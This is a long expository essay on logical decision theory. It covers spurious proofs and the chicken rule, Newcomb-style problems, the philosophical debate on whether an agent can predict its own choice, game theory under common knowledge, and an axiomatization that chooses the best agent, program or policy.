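The agent takes action 1 only in models that contain a pseudo-proof that it doesn't, and the utility is 0 in all of those models. The conditional "A = 1 ⇒ U = 0" is true in these models but useless for predicting what action 1 would lead to. The agent with the explicit chicken rule fails in the same way, because only a pseudo-proof can make it take action 1.

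This failure is hard to detect because the agent has chosen optimally by the definition in *Third-person counterfactuals*. PA does not prove A ≠ 1, because it would then also prove "A = 1 ⇒ U = 10" and the agent would take action 1. So PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and neither conditional rests on a premise that PA refutes.

The argument works because the agent and the world refer to provability in the same theory, so it does not apply to an agent that searches for proofs in a theory stronger than PA. But one can rewrite the world to refer to provability in the stronger theory, and an agent that uses that theory will fail in the new world.

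### Self-knowledge and missing payoffs

Benson-Tilsen calls the chicken rule "not a wholly satisfactory solution", because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. In a sound theory step 1 never triggers, so the agent might take it for dead code and delete it, which could make the spurious proofs possible again.

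The rule is also hard to adapt to probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to immediately take any action that has probability 0. Benson-Tilsen notes that in one framework that assigns probabilities to logical statements, this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal. Benson-Tilsen still considers the loss of self-knowledge possibly unavoidable for agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs, and sees this as a reason to study agents that don't.

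A more practical limitation is that the agent needs a provable payoff for every action. If one is missing, Slepnev's program gives up. For example, a world might reward action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it isn't. Action 1 is the right choice, but PA proves no payoff for either action. The version without the chicken rule falls back on its default action, which may be wrong.

One commenter suggested counting an unprovable payoff as 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work, but he was reluctant to call the result optimal because worlds of this kind often come from games between players who differ, and he did not want to suggest that he had a good solution for those.

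Even a trivial difference between players can be enough. Suppose X and Y play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same program, except that in step 1 X checks "defect" first and Y checks "cooperate" first. A player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector, and the other payoffs lie in between. We again assume PA is sound.

1. PA has models in which "PA is inconsistent" is true. Every sentence counts as provable there, so each player takes the action it checks first. X defects, Y cooperates, and they get 5 and 0.
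2. A payoff that PA proves for an action must hold in every model where the player takes that action. So the only payoff X could prove for defecting is 5, and the only one Y could prove for cooperating is 0.
3. Y therefore does not cooperate, since defecting always pays more than 0.
4. If X had a proof that defecting pays 5, X would defect, because no payoff is higher. But Y does not cooperate, so X would not get 5 and the proved conditional would be false.
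5. So X has no provable payoff for defecting, and it breaks down.

Two players who check the actions in the same order would both have cooperated. The order in which the agent runs its checks determines what happens in the non-standard models, and therefore what the agent can prove.

Step 3 assumes that the agent can tell which of two payoffs is larger, so even provable payoffs may not be enough. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (cousin_it is Slepnev's username) points out that the algorithm seems to work when payoffs are whole numbers or fractions, but not when they are real numbers.

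### Replacing the agent at random

Another way to keep every action possible, proposed by a commenter on Slepnev's post, is to imagine that with a small probability p another program takes the agent's place and acts at random. The agent uses this hypothetical replacement only to compare its expected payoff given action 1 with its expected payoff given action 2. Both actions have nonzero probability, so both expected payoffs are defined.

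In Newcomb's problem the result depends on what happens to the two calls to agent(), one for the prediction and one for the choice.

Suppose a replacement always affects both calls and gives both the same random action. The prediction then always matches the choice. The payoff is 1,000,000 given action 1 and 1,000 given action 2, whatever p is, so taking one box has the higher payoff.

Now suppose that each call has its own independent chance p of replacement, and that the replacement picks each action with probability 1/2. Let q be the probability that the prediction is action 1. If the agent normally takes one box, q is 1 − p/2, and if it normally takes both, q is p/2. Because the replacements are independent, learning which action the choice turned out to be does not change q. So:

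- Given action 1, the expected payoff is q × 1,000,000.
- Given action 2, the expected payoff is q × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Taking both boxes wins by 1,000 for every p. With p = 1%, the figures are:

| Replacement | Agent's normal action | Expected payoff given action 1 | Expected payoff given action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both calls together | 1 or 2 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Each call independently | 1 | 995,000 | 996,000 |
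| Each call independently | 2 | 5,000 | 6,000 |

An agent that reasons with independent replacements therefore takes both boxes. Since the replacements are imaginary, it actually receives 1,000.

The commenter had assumed independent replacements and still concluded that taking one box wins. But that calculation treated "A = 1" as a single event, as if one replacement changed both calls. Slepnev pointed out that the two calls affect the payoff differently. He agreed that replacing them together solves the problem, but thought that assumption too strong. He also doubted that independent replacement would work. The commenter answered that the probabilities can be defined in any way, since nobody has to implement them.

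That freedom is a problem because the answer depends on the definition. Suppose that when a replacement changes the choice, it also changes the prediction to the same action with probability c. For very small p, taking one box is better if c is above roughly 1 in 1,000, and taking both is better if c is below that. The code of world() doesn't specify c. Whoever chooses it has to decide to what extent the two calls count as the same agent, which the proof search was meant to work out from the code.

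## What the axioms may say about the agent's own choice

The chicken rule keeps the agent's action unprovable, but the agent that tries the best payoff first does well even though Peano Arithmetic proves its action. So it is unclear how much the axioms may imply about the decision.

Nesov answered that the agent may have any correct definition of its action, but must not find out which action that is while it is still deliberating. He gave one argument about the action and a similar one about the payoff.

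### Why the agent must not know A or U

Both arguments concern an agent that collects action-payoff conditionals and acts on the one with the highest payoff. We assume that its theory is consistent and that it still has time to search. Suppose it knows its action:

1. The agent has proved A = 1, so A ≠ 2.
2. It can therefore prove "A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000,000,000".
3. No honest conditional promises as much, so the agent takes action 2.
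4. Since A is by definition what agent() returns, the theory proves A = 2. It also proves A = 1, so it is inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.

Knowing the payoff causes the same problem in one more step. Suppose the agent has proved U = 1,000,000. From the code of world() it also proves "A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000". If A were 2, the payoff would be both a million and a thousand, so A ≠ 2, and the argument continues as before. This step requires a conditional whose payoff differs from the known one. If every action leads to the known payoff, knowing it is harmless, but then the agent can't influence the outcome.

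The agent acts on the conditional with the billion, and "A = 2" is then a theorem because the axioms describe the program that acted. The agent itself never proves "A = 2", and the theory contains no rule that derives it from the conditional.

The arguments therefore restrict when the agent may learn its action, but not what the axioms may imply. An agent can safely prove A = 1 after finishing its comparison. During the comparison, it has to treat A as "whatever this program returns" and cannot replace it with "1". Nesov left this timing condition informal and listed it as an open problem.

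### Can a person predict a choice while making it?

Philosophers had debated the same question about people for decades. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two claims:

- Weak thesis: someone who is choosing among options does not give any of them a probability of zero or one.
- Strong thesis: someone who is choosing among options does not give them any probabilities at all.

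He lists Shackle, Ginet, Pears, Goldman, Jeffrey, Schick and Isaac Levi as defenders of some version of the weak thesis. The main defenders of the strong thesis are Wolfgang Spohn and Levi.

Nesov's first argument amounts to a proof of the weak thesis for one kind of program. The case for people is less clear, because they don't usually act on whatever follows from a contradiction. Levi's reason for the thesis is that an option you are sure you won't take is no longer an option, even if you have the power to take it and would prefer it. Rabinowicz calls this controversial and accepts it only for the sake of argument. He also describes a milder reading, in which the mind has separate modules for belief and choice. You could then predict your choice as an observer of yourself, but the part of you that chooses would have no access to the prediction. A program could implement this literally by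 keeping theorems about A away from the routine that compares payoffs.

The arguments for the strong thesis use bets. On a common view, giving an event a probability of 0.45 means being willing to pay up to 90 for a ticket that returns 200 if the event happens. Spohn argued that this makes no sense for your own current options. Suppose option X is worth 4 units less to you than option Y. Someone offers you a ticket that costs 10 and returns 15 if you do X. The net gain of 5 makes X the better option, so you buy the ticket and do X. If the ticket instead costs 4 and returns 6, the net gain is only 2, and you decline. Both tickets cost two thirds of the prize, so your willingness to bet depends on the net gain rather than the odds, and it can't be used to assign a probability to your doing X.

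Rabinowicz objects that buying the first ticket makes sense only if you are certain that you will then do X, and the weak thesis denies that you can be certain of your own rational choice. The argument can work without that certainty, since an offered bet changes how likely you are to do X even if you aren't certain. But then it applies equally to what you will do next year, because a bet on that would also give you a new motive. Levi, however, wanted to allow people to predict their future choices.

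Levi's own argument has three steps:

1. If you are certain not to take an option, it is not open to you. (This is the weak thesis.)
2. If you give your options probabilities, the irrational ones must get zero. Suppose X is the better option. You would be willing to do X and also bet on X, even at a price equal to the prize, because you would simply get your money back. So your probability for X must be one.
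3. Only rational options would then be open to you, and principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. So you cannot give your options probabilities.

Step 2 is the weak point, because being willing to do two things together does not mean being willing to do one of them alone. Rabinowicz gives the example of a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is happy to change lanes and accelerate but would not want to accelerate if there were any doubt about changing lanes. Similarly, a bet that can at most return its price is acceptable only if you are sure to do X, so the argument has to assume the certainty it claims to derive.

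These objections seem right to me about the betting arguments, but they don't settle whether predicting its own choice helps an agent choose.

For axioms in first-order logic, only the weak thesis matters, because such a theory proves "A = 2", refutes it or leaves it open. The strong thesis matters once probabilities come in, as with the random replacements of the agent. The strong thesis need not rule out evidential decision theory, which uses only the probabilities of outcomes given actions. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent could have these without assigning probabilities to the actions themselves. But the agent's other beliefs can easily fix the probabilities of its actions by accident. Suppose the agent believes that the prediction in Newcomb's problem matches its choice with probability 90%, given either choice and given either prediction. Two equations in two unknowns then give a probability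 of 1/2 that the agent takes one box. If the predictor is perfect, the equations require only that taking one box be as likely as the prediction of it, and they don't fix that probability, much as Ax1 and Ax2 leave one model for each action.

### Gaifman's paradoxes of choice

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, traces the trouble with self-prediction to the kind of circularity found in the Liar sentence, "What I am saying now is false". He gives two examples.

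In the Irrational Man problem, Adam can take either the left box or both boxes. Each box holds $10. A completely trustworthy Mr. Z. promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. Without the promise, taking both boxes is rational, so Adam considers taking only the left one. But if that earns him the bonus, it is the rational choice and earns no bonus. He then reconsiders taking both, but the same reasoning applies. He will immediately regret whichever option he chooses.

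One can try to write this down as axioms, with a constant B for the action that pays more. Let action 1 (the left box) pay 10 and action 2 (both boxes) pay 20, and add 100 to whichever action is not B:

- If B = 1, action 1 pays 10 and action 2 pays 120, so B = 2.
- If B = 2, action 1 pays 110 and action 2 pays 20, so B = 1.

These axioms have no model. Some people told Gaifman that the game was inconsistent for much the same reason, but he disagreed. In his view, whether a choice is rational depends on what the chooser believes. Someone who takes the left box on a whim, believing that both boxes would be better, acts irrationally and gets $110. So Mr. Z.'s promise describes a possible world. But the promise is useless to Adam while he deliberates, and he should ignore it and take both boxes.

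In the other example, Cassandra predicts people's behaviour well. Eve is inclined to lend $1,000 to Clive, who promises to return it with $500 interest. Cassandra advises against the loan but also predicts that Eve will make it. Eve weights Cassandra's opinion by Cassandra's record. In one of Gaifman's sets of numbers, Eve first gives Cassandra's probabilities a weight of 0.8 and her own 0.2. The expected value of lending is then −0.86, so Eve should refuse. But refusing would prove Cassandra wrong about Eve. Cassandra's weight would drop to 0.7 and the expected value would rise to 0.36, so Eve should lend. Lending would confirm the prediction and restore Cassandra's weight, so Eve should refuse again.

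His solution is that Eve can't use Cassandra's advice as a reason for her choice and also use that choice as evidence about Cassandra's reliability, so she should leave out the second prediction and refuse the loan.

### Reasons that do not mention the choosing

Gaifman describes a choice from the agent's point of view with sentences of the form "I make X true, for reasons R". His acyclicity principle is that R may refer to X, but not to the choosing of X. For example, your reason for going to the airport can be that it will save a friend a taxi fare, but it can't be that you are going to choose to go. He makes one exception, for choices that send a signal to somebody else, such as going to the airport so that your friend sees you chose to come.

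The principle forbids any estimate of how likely the agent is to choose X, because such an estimate refers to the choosing. Both the weak and the strong thesis follow from it, as constraints on what may enter into deliberation. It also forbids probabilistic connections between the choice and anything the agent thinks the choice has no bearing on, because these bring in self-prediction indirectly. Suppose Eve faces Newcomb's problem and thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is in the box, but only a 1% chance if she takes both boxes. An inequality in the paper then implies that the probability that she takes one box is at least the difference, 49%.

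Some forecasts of a decision are harmless. Suppose you know your preferences and only have a slow calculation left to do. A friend who calculates faster tells you which option you will choose, and you take it. Gaifman sees nothing incoherent here, because you had already chosen to do whatever the calculation favoured. A program can also safely take the action it is told it will take, provided the report is reliable. But if it adds "A = 1" to its axioms and keeps searching, Nesov's first argument applies.

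Nesov's external choice rule respects the principle, because the agent's reasons are conditionals about what each action leads to. Ax3 violates it, because it can be used to derive what the agent will choose from the agent's rationality, and the result can then be used in further comparisons. The spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem is circular in another way. The agent makes the proof's conclusion true by acting on it, which is closer to the circularity of "What I am saying now is true".

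The chicken rule is a harder case. Under this rule, the agent treats a proof that it won't take an action as a reason to take it, so the rule plainly refers to the agent's own choice. But in a sound theory the agent never finds such a proof, and the rule exists to keep forecasts of the choice out of the comparison between actions. The principle seems too strict if it is meant to cover an agent's code as well as its reasons on a given occasion.

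### The principle in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem

Douglas Hofstadter argued that two rational players in the Prisoner's Dilemma should cooperate, since rationality must lead both to the same choice, and mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. Gaifman rejects this argument as circular because it uses the player's own future choice to infer the other's. He adds that the reasoning can be continued until it refutes itself, since a player who expects the other to cooperate does better by defecting. He makes the same objection to an argument from the similarity of twins. Two identical coins tossed in separate rooms land the same way no more often than two different fair coins.

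But he accepts a version that starts from facts that make it likely the other player will do the same, without relying on either player's reasons. Two copies of a deterministic program seem to be such a case. Unlike two coins, they always return the same output, and one can prove this from the code without knowing the output. So the principle allows the proof by which Slepnev's agent cooperates with its copy.

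The principle alone does not settle Newcomb's problem. If Eve's choice has no bearing on the contents of the box, she may not use the evidence that people who take one box get rich, and she should take both. If her choice does have a bearing on the contents, she may use that evidence and should take one. The contents were fixed in the past, which would normally decide the matter in favor of taking both, but Gaifman favors taking one. He imagines a world where people play the game many thousands of times, with prizes of $10,000 and $10,010 for the successful choices, and those who take one box keep getting rich. He predicts that he would soon switch to one box, and suspects that David Lewis, a well-known defender of taking both, would too.

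This argument appeals to how persuasive the evidence would be, and a defender of two boxes can agree that the switch would happen without agreeing that it is rational. For someone writing axioms, it is more useful to know that the principle gives no answer without a list of what the choice can affect. Ax2 provides one by making the payoff depend on A alone. A version that holds the prediction fixed provides a different list and leads to the opposite decision.

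### Theories of games that include the players' rationality

In the 1980s, game theorists including Michael Bacharach and Cristina Bicchieri worked on theories that describe what the players know as well as what they can do. Such a theory may include the statement that the players are rational, and even that they know the theory.

The strongest assumption of this kind is common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of students who each know that their instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else knows. Once one of them says so aloud, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

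Bicchieri (1989), in *Self-refuting theories of strategic interaction*, derived a contradiction from the assumptions that the players are rational and have common knowledge of the theory of the game. It arises in certain finite games in which the players move in turn and see every earlier move. A small example shows how this can happen. Ann and Ben take turns, and each can stop the game or continue:

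| Move | Result of stopping | Result of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Ann | Ann 1, Ben 0 | Ben moves |
| 2, Ben | Ann 0, Ben 2 | Ann moves |
| 3, Ann | Ann 3, Ben 1 | Ann 2, Ben 4 |

The usual method, backward induction, starts from the last move. At move 3 Ann would stop, because stopping gives her 3 and continuing gives her 2. Ben would therefore get only 1 by continuing at move 2, so he would stop and get 2. Ann would then get 0 by continuing at move 1, so she stops and gets 1.

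If Ben gets to move and the whole theory is common knowledge, he can prove that Ann stopped at move 1, but he can also see that she didn't. His knowledge is contradictory and implies anything about move 3, so it no longer gives him a reason to stop. Ann's reason for stopping at move 1 depended on what Ben would do in this situation. The move that the theory rules out thus has the same role as "A = 2" in Newcomb's problem.

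*Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* claims that backward induction does not require common knowledge of rationality. A later result of Bicchieri's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* proves, requires that the player at every move be rational, know that they are rational, know the game, and know what the next player will know. Ben has to know what Ann will know at move 3, but not what she knew at move 1, so her unexpected move need not contradict anything he knows.

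A reply to the 1989 paper derives another contradiction even from the minimal beliefs, and concludes that a theory of a game also has to state how players revise their beliefs after a surprise. Game theorists also disagree about whether common knowledge is at fault. The survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* lists several authors who find common knowledge of rationality problematic or inconsistent in such games, but it also lists Aumann, who derived backward induction from that assumption.

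Requiring players to know that they are rational also conflicts with the weak thesis. At move 1 Ann knows the game, her own rationality and what Ben would do, so she can infer that she will stop. Rabinowicz reports a proposal by Schick that avoids this in games with a single move. Each player believes that the others are rational, and that they believe the same of everyone else, but needs no opinion about his or her own rationality, because players can work out their best action without assuming that they will take it.

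The contradictions can arise even without games with several moves. *Analogues of the Liar Paradox in Systems of Epistemic Logic* uses Gödel's methods to show that certain plausible principles of rationality that game theorists presuppose are inconsistent in their naive form.

 

The 1987 dissertation gives three versions of the Liar, replacing "true" with "provable", "self-evident" and "justifiable". Ax3′, the choice axiom about provable conditionals, failed in a similar way.

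### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

So far, a proof that the agent will not take some action has been a problem for its reasoning, because assuming that it does take the action then leads to a contradiction. Nate Soares took a more positive view of such inconsistencies. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects his replies to questions about functional decision theory, which he helped develop there. Under this theory, an agent chooses the output of its decision algorithm that has the best effects across all instances of that algorithm.

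A full description of a deterministic agent and its world is consistent with only one action, so every other action contradicts that description. This is true however the agent is designed, but the design determines which actions contradict the description, and a good design ensures that the bad actions do.

In a variant of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent sees a million in the second box. A predictor put it there only because it predicted that the agent would leave the other box alone even after seeing the money. If the predictor is perfect, taking both boxes contradicts the description of the situation. An agent that would take both never sees the million, though many philosophers would still advise taking both because the million is in plain view. Similarly, suppose a cook serves you only dishes that he correctly predicts you will eat. If you are willing to refuse a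 dish you dislike, he never serves it to you, even though you could have proved, on being served it, that you would eat it.

One participant in a forum discussion of these cases objected that you cannot make your own situation inconsistent, because any situation you are in must be possible. He preferred to say that a program receives an input representing the situation, and that some programs never receive certain inputs. Another participant replied that this is not general enough, because an agent may also predict its action by its own reasoning, without any special input. The chicken rule, for example, depends on what the agent's theory proves.

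Comparing the actions is a more serious difficulty. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that functional decision theory has to assess what would be in the box if the theory recommended something else, even when it is impossible for the theory to do so. This requires a method for working out the consequences of an impossible supposition, and the motto doesn't include one. The motto describes the result of a good decision, whereas Nesov's arguments are about what the agent may use to reach one, so the two are compatible.

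In the transparent-boxes problem, a theory that describes a perfect predictor proves A = 1 once it includes the axiom "the second box contains a million." By Nesov's first argument, an agent that collects conditionals may then take both boxes. One way to prevent this is to leave the observation out of the axioms and let the agent choose in advance what it will do if it sees the million.

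## Quantifying over agents and choosing the best one

The commenter who wrote Ax3 accepted that it leads to a contradiction and proposed a different set of axioms. These describe many agents instead of the single agent in Ax1 and Ax2. Some agents take one box, others take both, and each receives its own payoff. The theory picks an agent with the highest payoff, and the decision is whatever that agent decides.

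In the commenter's notation, X ranges over all possible agents, Decides(X) is the action that X takes, and Receives(X) is its payoff. BestX is the argmax of Receives(X), the agent with the highest payoff. The commenter claimed that "Decision = 1" is then easy to prove, even if nobody knows which agent BestX is, and that the axioms don't seem to lead to contradictions. A follow-up comment suggested that a program, agent(), could use the axioms by searching for a proof that the best agent takes some action, then taking that action itself. This would put the choice rule back inside the theory and let the agent prove things about its decision without contradicting itself.

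The claim about contradictions is right for Newcomb's problem. The proof, however, needs more axioms than the commenter gave.

### The argmax as an axiom

First-order logic has no symbol for argmax, but a constant and a quantifier can do the same work:

(W1) For all X: Decides(X) = 1 ⇒ Receives(X) = 1,000,000

(W2) For all X: Decides(X) = 2 ⇒ Receives(X) = 1,000

(B) For all X: Receives(X) ≤ Receives(BestX)

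(D) Decision = Decides(BestX)

Decides and Receives are function symbols that map an agent to a number. The constant BestX names an agent, and the constant Decision names a number. The variables of first-order logic range over all objects, so a strict version would add a predicate "is an agent" and restrict X to the objects that satisfy it. W1 and W2 replace Ax2 as the world axioms, and B and D replace Ax3.

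### Two models with the wrong decision

"Decision = 1" does not follow from these four axioms. One countermodel has a single agent, which takes both boxes and receives 1,000. W1 is true because nobody takes one box, and W2 is true because the agent receives the right amount. The agent is the best because it is the only one, so BestX refers to it and Decision is 2.

A model finder asked for a model in which Decision is not 1 would return this one at once. The commenter meant X to range over all possible agents, including some that take one box, but no axiom guarantees that such an agent exists.

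Adding one is not enough, because one agent could take one box and receive a million while another takes action 3 and receives two million. The world axioms allow this because they don't specify the payoff for action 3. In that case, Decision is 3.

We can exclude both models with two more axioms:

(E1) For some X: Decides(X) = 1

(E2) For all X: Decides(X) = 1 ∨ Decides(X) = 2

Now the proof works:

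1. By E1, some agent takes one box. Call it C. By W1, C receives 1,000,000.
2. By B, BestX receives at least 1,000,000.
3. If BestX took both boxes, it would receive 1,000 by W2, which contradicts line 2.
4. By E2, BestX takes one box. By D, Decision = 1.

E1 looks suspicious, since it mentions only the right action. If we swap the two payoffs, the better action is 2, but a model with a single agent that takes action 1 satisfies all the axioms and makes Decision 1. Somebody who writes only E1 has to know the answer already. The remedy is to add the same axiom for the other action:

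(E3) For some X: Decides(X) = 2

With both E1 and E3, the theory proves Decision = 1 for the original payoffs and Decision = 2 for the swapped ones. The two axioms list the available actions without ranking them.

If X ranges over programs and Decides(X) is what X returns, we don't have to assume E1 and E3, because the programs "return 1" and "return 2" are examples that we can check using arithmetic. E2 is then false, because some programs return 3 and others never halt. We can limit X to programs that return 1 or 2, or assign a payoff of 0 to all the others.

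### A model with two agents

To show that the full set of axioms is consistent, we need one model. Two agents are enough:

| Agent | Decides | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| K | 2 | 1,000 |

Let BestX name C and let Decision be 1. C satisfies W1 and K satisfies W2. No agent receives more than C does, each of the two actions is taken by at least one agent, and no agent takes any other action.

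The same method works for many other worlds. If the world axioms do not mention BestX or Decision, and they have a model in which some agent receives at least as much as every other agent, we can let BestX name such an agent and Decision name its action. This makes B and D true without changing anything else in the model, so B and D cannot introduce a contradiction.

### Why the old contradiction does not return

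The theory now proves Decision = 1, so by the principle of explosion it also proves absurd conditionals such as "Decision = 2 ⇒ Receives(BestX) = 1,000,000,000". With Ax3, such a conditional was enough to rule out the right action. Here it has no effect, because B compares the payoffs that agents receive, not conditionals. Ruling out Decision = 1 would require an agent that takes both boxes and receives more than a million, which W2 excludes.

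The comparison also remains meaningful because an agent, K, takes both boxes, which is the rejected action. The premise of "Decides(K) = 2 ⇒ Receives(K) = 1,000" is therefore true, and the same implication with a billion in place of 1,000 is false. Under Ax1 and Ax2 the two actions occurred in separate models, but here both occur in the same model, and proving Decision = 1 rules out neither.

Quantifying over agents would not be enough without the takers. To see this, replace B and D with a version of the old choice rule:

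For all actions a1 and a2 and all payoffs w1 and w2, if every agent X that decides a1 receives w1, every agent X that decides a2 receives w2, and w1 > w2, then Decision ≠ a2.

If a1 is 7, the rule excludes both 1 and 2, because nobody takes action 7 and so it is vacuously true that everyone who takes it receives a billion. If we limit a1 and a2 to actions 1 and 2, each action has a taker and therefore only one payoff, so the rule excludes only action 2. If we remove K, the contradiction returns, because every claim about those who take both boxes is vacuously true again.

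The program from the follow-up comment also handles the five-and-ten problem. Agents that take 5 receive 5, agents that take 10 receive 10, and the program searches for a proof of "Decision = 5" or "Decision = 10". If it found a proof of "Decision = 5", it would take 5, but that would not make the statement true, because other agents would still take 10 and receive more. The step "if the statement has a proof, then it is true" therefore fails, so Löb's theorem gives no spurious proof. The program finds the short proof of "Decision = 10" and takes the ten dollars, without needing a limit on proof length or the chicken rule.

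The program can even prove which action it will take. If the constant M names the program, adding "Decides(M) = 10" to the axioms does not change the comparison, because the payoff of action 5 comes from the agents that take it. Nesov's argument that an agent must not know its action applies to agents that act on conditionals about that action.

This safety comes from the world axioms, which give the payoff of every agent. Here the payoff depends only on the action, so comparing agents amounts to comparing actions, and W1 and W2 contain the same information as Nesov's utility function F. His agent had to find F by proof, but these axioms state it.

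### Ties and missing maxima

Many agents may take one box, and B does not determine which of them BestX names. This is harmless, because they all make the same decision.

A tie between actions matters more. If taking one box and taking both each pay 1,000, BestX can name an agent of either kind. There are models with Decision = 1 and models with Decision = 2, so the theory is consistent but proves neither, and a program that waits for a proof never acts. One can break ties in favour of the lower number:

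For all X: Receives(X) = Receives(BestX) ⇒ Decides(BestX) ≤ Decides(X)

Two other readings of "argmax" produce contradictions when agents tie. If BestX must receive strictly more than every other agent, the axioms are inconsistent when two agents take one box. If Decision must equal the action of every agent with the highest payoff, a tie between actions 1 and 2 implies 1 = 2. B avoids both problems because it only requires that no agent receives more than BestX.

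Sometimes there is no highest payoff. Newcomb's problem has one, since C receives a million and nobody can receive more. But suppose each agent picks a whole number and receives that amount, and every number is picked by some agent. If BestX picks n, another agent picks n + 1 and receives more, which contradicts B. The fault is in B, not in this world, because a constant always names something, so B assumes that a best agent exists.

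One can instead write "if some agent receives at least as much as every other, then BestX is such an agent". The theory is then consistent even for this world, but it determines the decision only if it proves that a best agent exists.

### Worlds that mention the decision

Inconsistency also returns if the payoffs depend on Decision. Let X receive 1 exactly when Decides(X) differs from Decision, and 0 otherwise. Keep B and D, and let both actions have takers:

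1. By D, BestX decides the same as Decision, so it receives 0.
2. Some other agent takes the other action and receives 1.
3. By B, no agent receives more than BestX, which contradicts lines 1 and 2.

So these axioms have no model. They would have one if every agent took action 1, since Decision would then be 1, everyone would receive 0, and nobody would do better. Agents that take the rejected action made its payoff meaningful in Newcomb's problem, but here they produce the contradiction.

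This world resembles Gaifman's example, in which a bonus depends on choosing irrationally. The method for building models does not apply to it, because we cannot fix the payoffs first and choose BestX afterwards. Other worlds can refer to Decision without contradiction. If X receives 1 when its action matches Decision and 0 otherwise, the axioms have models with Decision = 1 and models with Decision = 2. In each model, the action that matches Decision is best only because it matches Decision.

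What if the world responds to the theory's proofs instead of to Decision itself? Let X receive 0 if the theory proves that Decision is the action X takes, and 1 otherwise. This theory has a model, since its actual theorems fix all the payoffs and BestX can then name one of the agents with the highest payoff. But it cannot prove Decision = 1:

1. If it did, agents that take action 1 would receive 0.
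2. A consistent theory does not also prove Decision = 2, so agents that take action 2 would receive 1.
3. BestX would take action 2 in this model, and the theorem "Decision = 1" would be false there. That is impossible, because theorems hold in every model.

The same argument rules out a proof of Decision = 2. Both actions therefore yield 1, and a program that waits for a proof never acts.

### Choosing a program for a machine

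Computer scientists already had definitions of this form, though they arrived at them for different reasons. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compared two of them. In the first, an agent is a function f that assigns an action to every possible sequence of observations, and the perfectly rational agent is the best such function:

f_opt = argmax over f of V(f, **E**)

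**E** is a set of environments, each with a probability, and V is the expected utility of what happens when the agent acts in them.

The trouble is that f ranges over functions that no real machine can carry out in time. Their example is tournament chess on a personal computer. The perfectly rational function always makes the best move, but a program that searches the whole game for that move loses on time. They therefore let the argmax range over programs for a given machine M:

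l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, **E**)

L_M is the set of programs that a machine M can run. Russell and Subramanian call the best of these bounded-optimal. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, though far fewer play legal chess. Because the number is finite, at least one program has the best expected result. But the definition does not identify that program, and Russell and Subramanian did not try to find it for chess.

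Researchers have found the best program for simpler tasks, such as a machine that sorts letters and has to act before the next one arrives. A program for this kind of task is a sequence of decision procedures, each with a running time and an expected quality. With a known deadline, the best program is the procedure with the highest expected quality that finishes in time. If each second of computation carries a fixed penalty, the best program is the procedure with the highest expected quality after subtracting its total penalty.

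In one example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within 10 seconds. If the machine runs the procedures in that order, there is a 50% chance that only the first has finished by the deadline and a 30% chance that the second has finished too, so the value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running only the 5-second procedure gives the same value, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. No other order does better, so several programs tie for best, and a designer can pick any of them.

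Russell and Subramanian optimise programs because designers control programs, not individual actions. They mention a game theory result that also depends on choosing programs instead of actions. When players with unlimited computation play the Prisoner's Dilemma for a fixed number of rounds, defecting is the only equilibrium. But Neyman's theorem gives an essentially cooperative equilibrium if each player is a simple machine whose number of states grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds.

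A designer can compare programs without reasoning from false premises, because the designer isn't one of the programs and can in principle run each one in the environment and see what payoff it gets. In the commenter's version, the agent itself has to make the comparison, so it needs to know the payoffs of agents other than itself.

### Choosing a whole policy

In 2010, Wei Dai changed his updateless decision theory so that the agent chooses a policy instead of a single action. His post was *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the formulas for both versions. In the first, the algorithm receives an input, computes the expected utility of each possible output, and returns the best one. In the second, UDT1.1, it considers mappings f that assign an output to every possible input. The expected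 utility of a mapping is:

EU(f) = the sum over all E of M(f, E) × U(E)

Each E lists one possible history for each of the programs that make up the world, and U(E) is the utility of E. M(f, E) is the probability that these programs would have those histories if the algorithm implemented the mapping f. The algorithm finds the mapping f* with the highest expected utility before it reads its input X, and then returns f*(X).

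Choosing a mapping from inputs to outputs, rather than a single output, matters when instances of the algorithm receive different inputs and have to coordinate. If two instances get paid only when their outputs differ, neither output looks better on its own, but a mapping can assign a different output to each input. Two such mappings tie for best, so the instances also have to break the tie in the same way.

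Choosing a mapping also solves the transparent-boxes problem, where the second box is full only for an agent that would take it alone on seeing the million. There are four mappings:

| Action if the box is full | Action if the box is empty | What the agent finds | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | A full box | 1,000,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | A full box | 1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | An empty box | 0 |
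| Both boxes | Both boxes | An empty box | 1,000 |

Two mappings tie for best, but both give the same action for a full box. If Decides(X) is a mapping instead of an action and Receives(X) is the payoff in the table, B and D select one of these two. The agent can then look into the boxes with no additions to the axioms used in the comparison.

Dai's formula has the same form as B and D, but a weaker basis. The algorithm implements only one mapping, so M has to supply probabilities for what would happen if it implemented another. Dai called M a "mathematical intuition", and McAllister notes that Dai does not explain how it works. In the commenter's axioms, other agents implement the other mappings, and Receives gives each of them a payoff.

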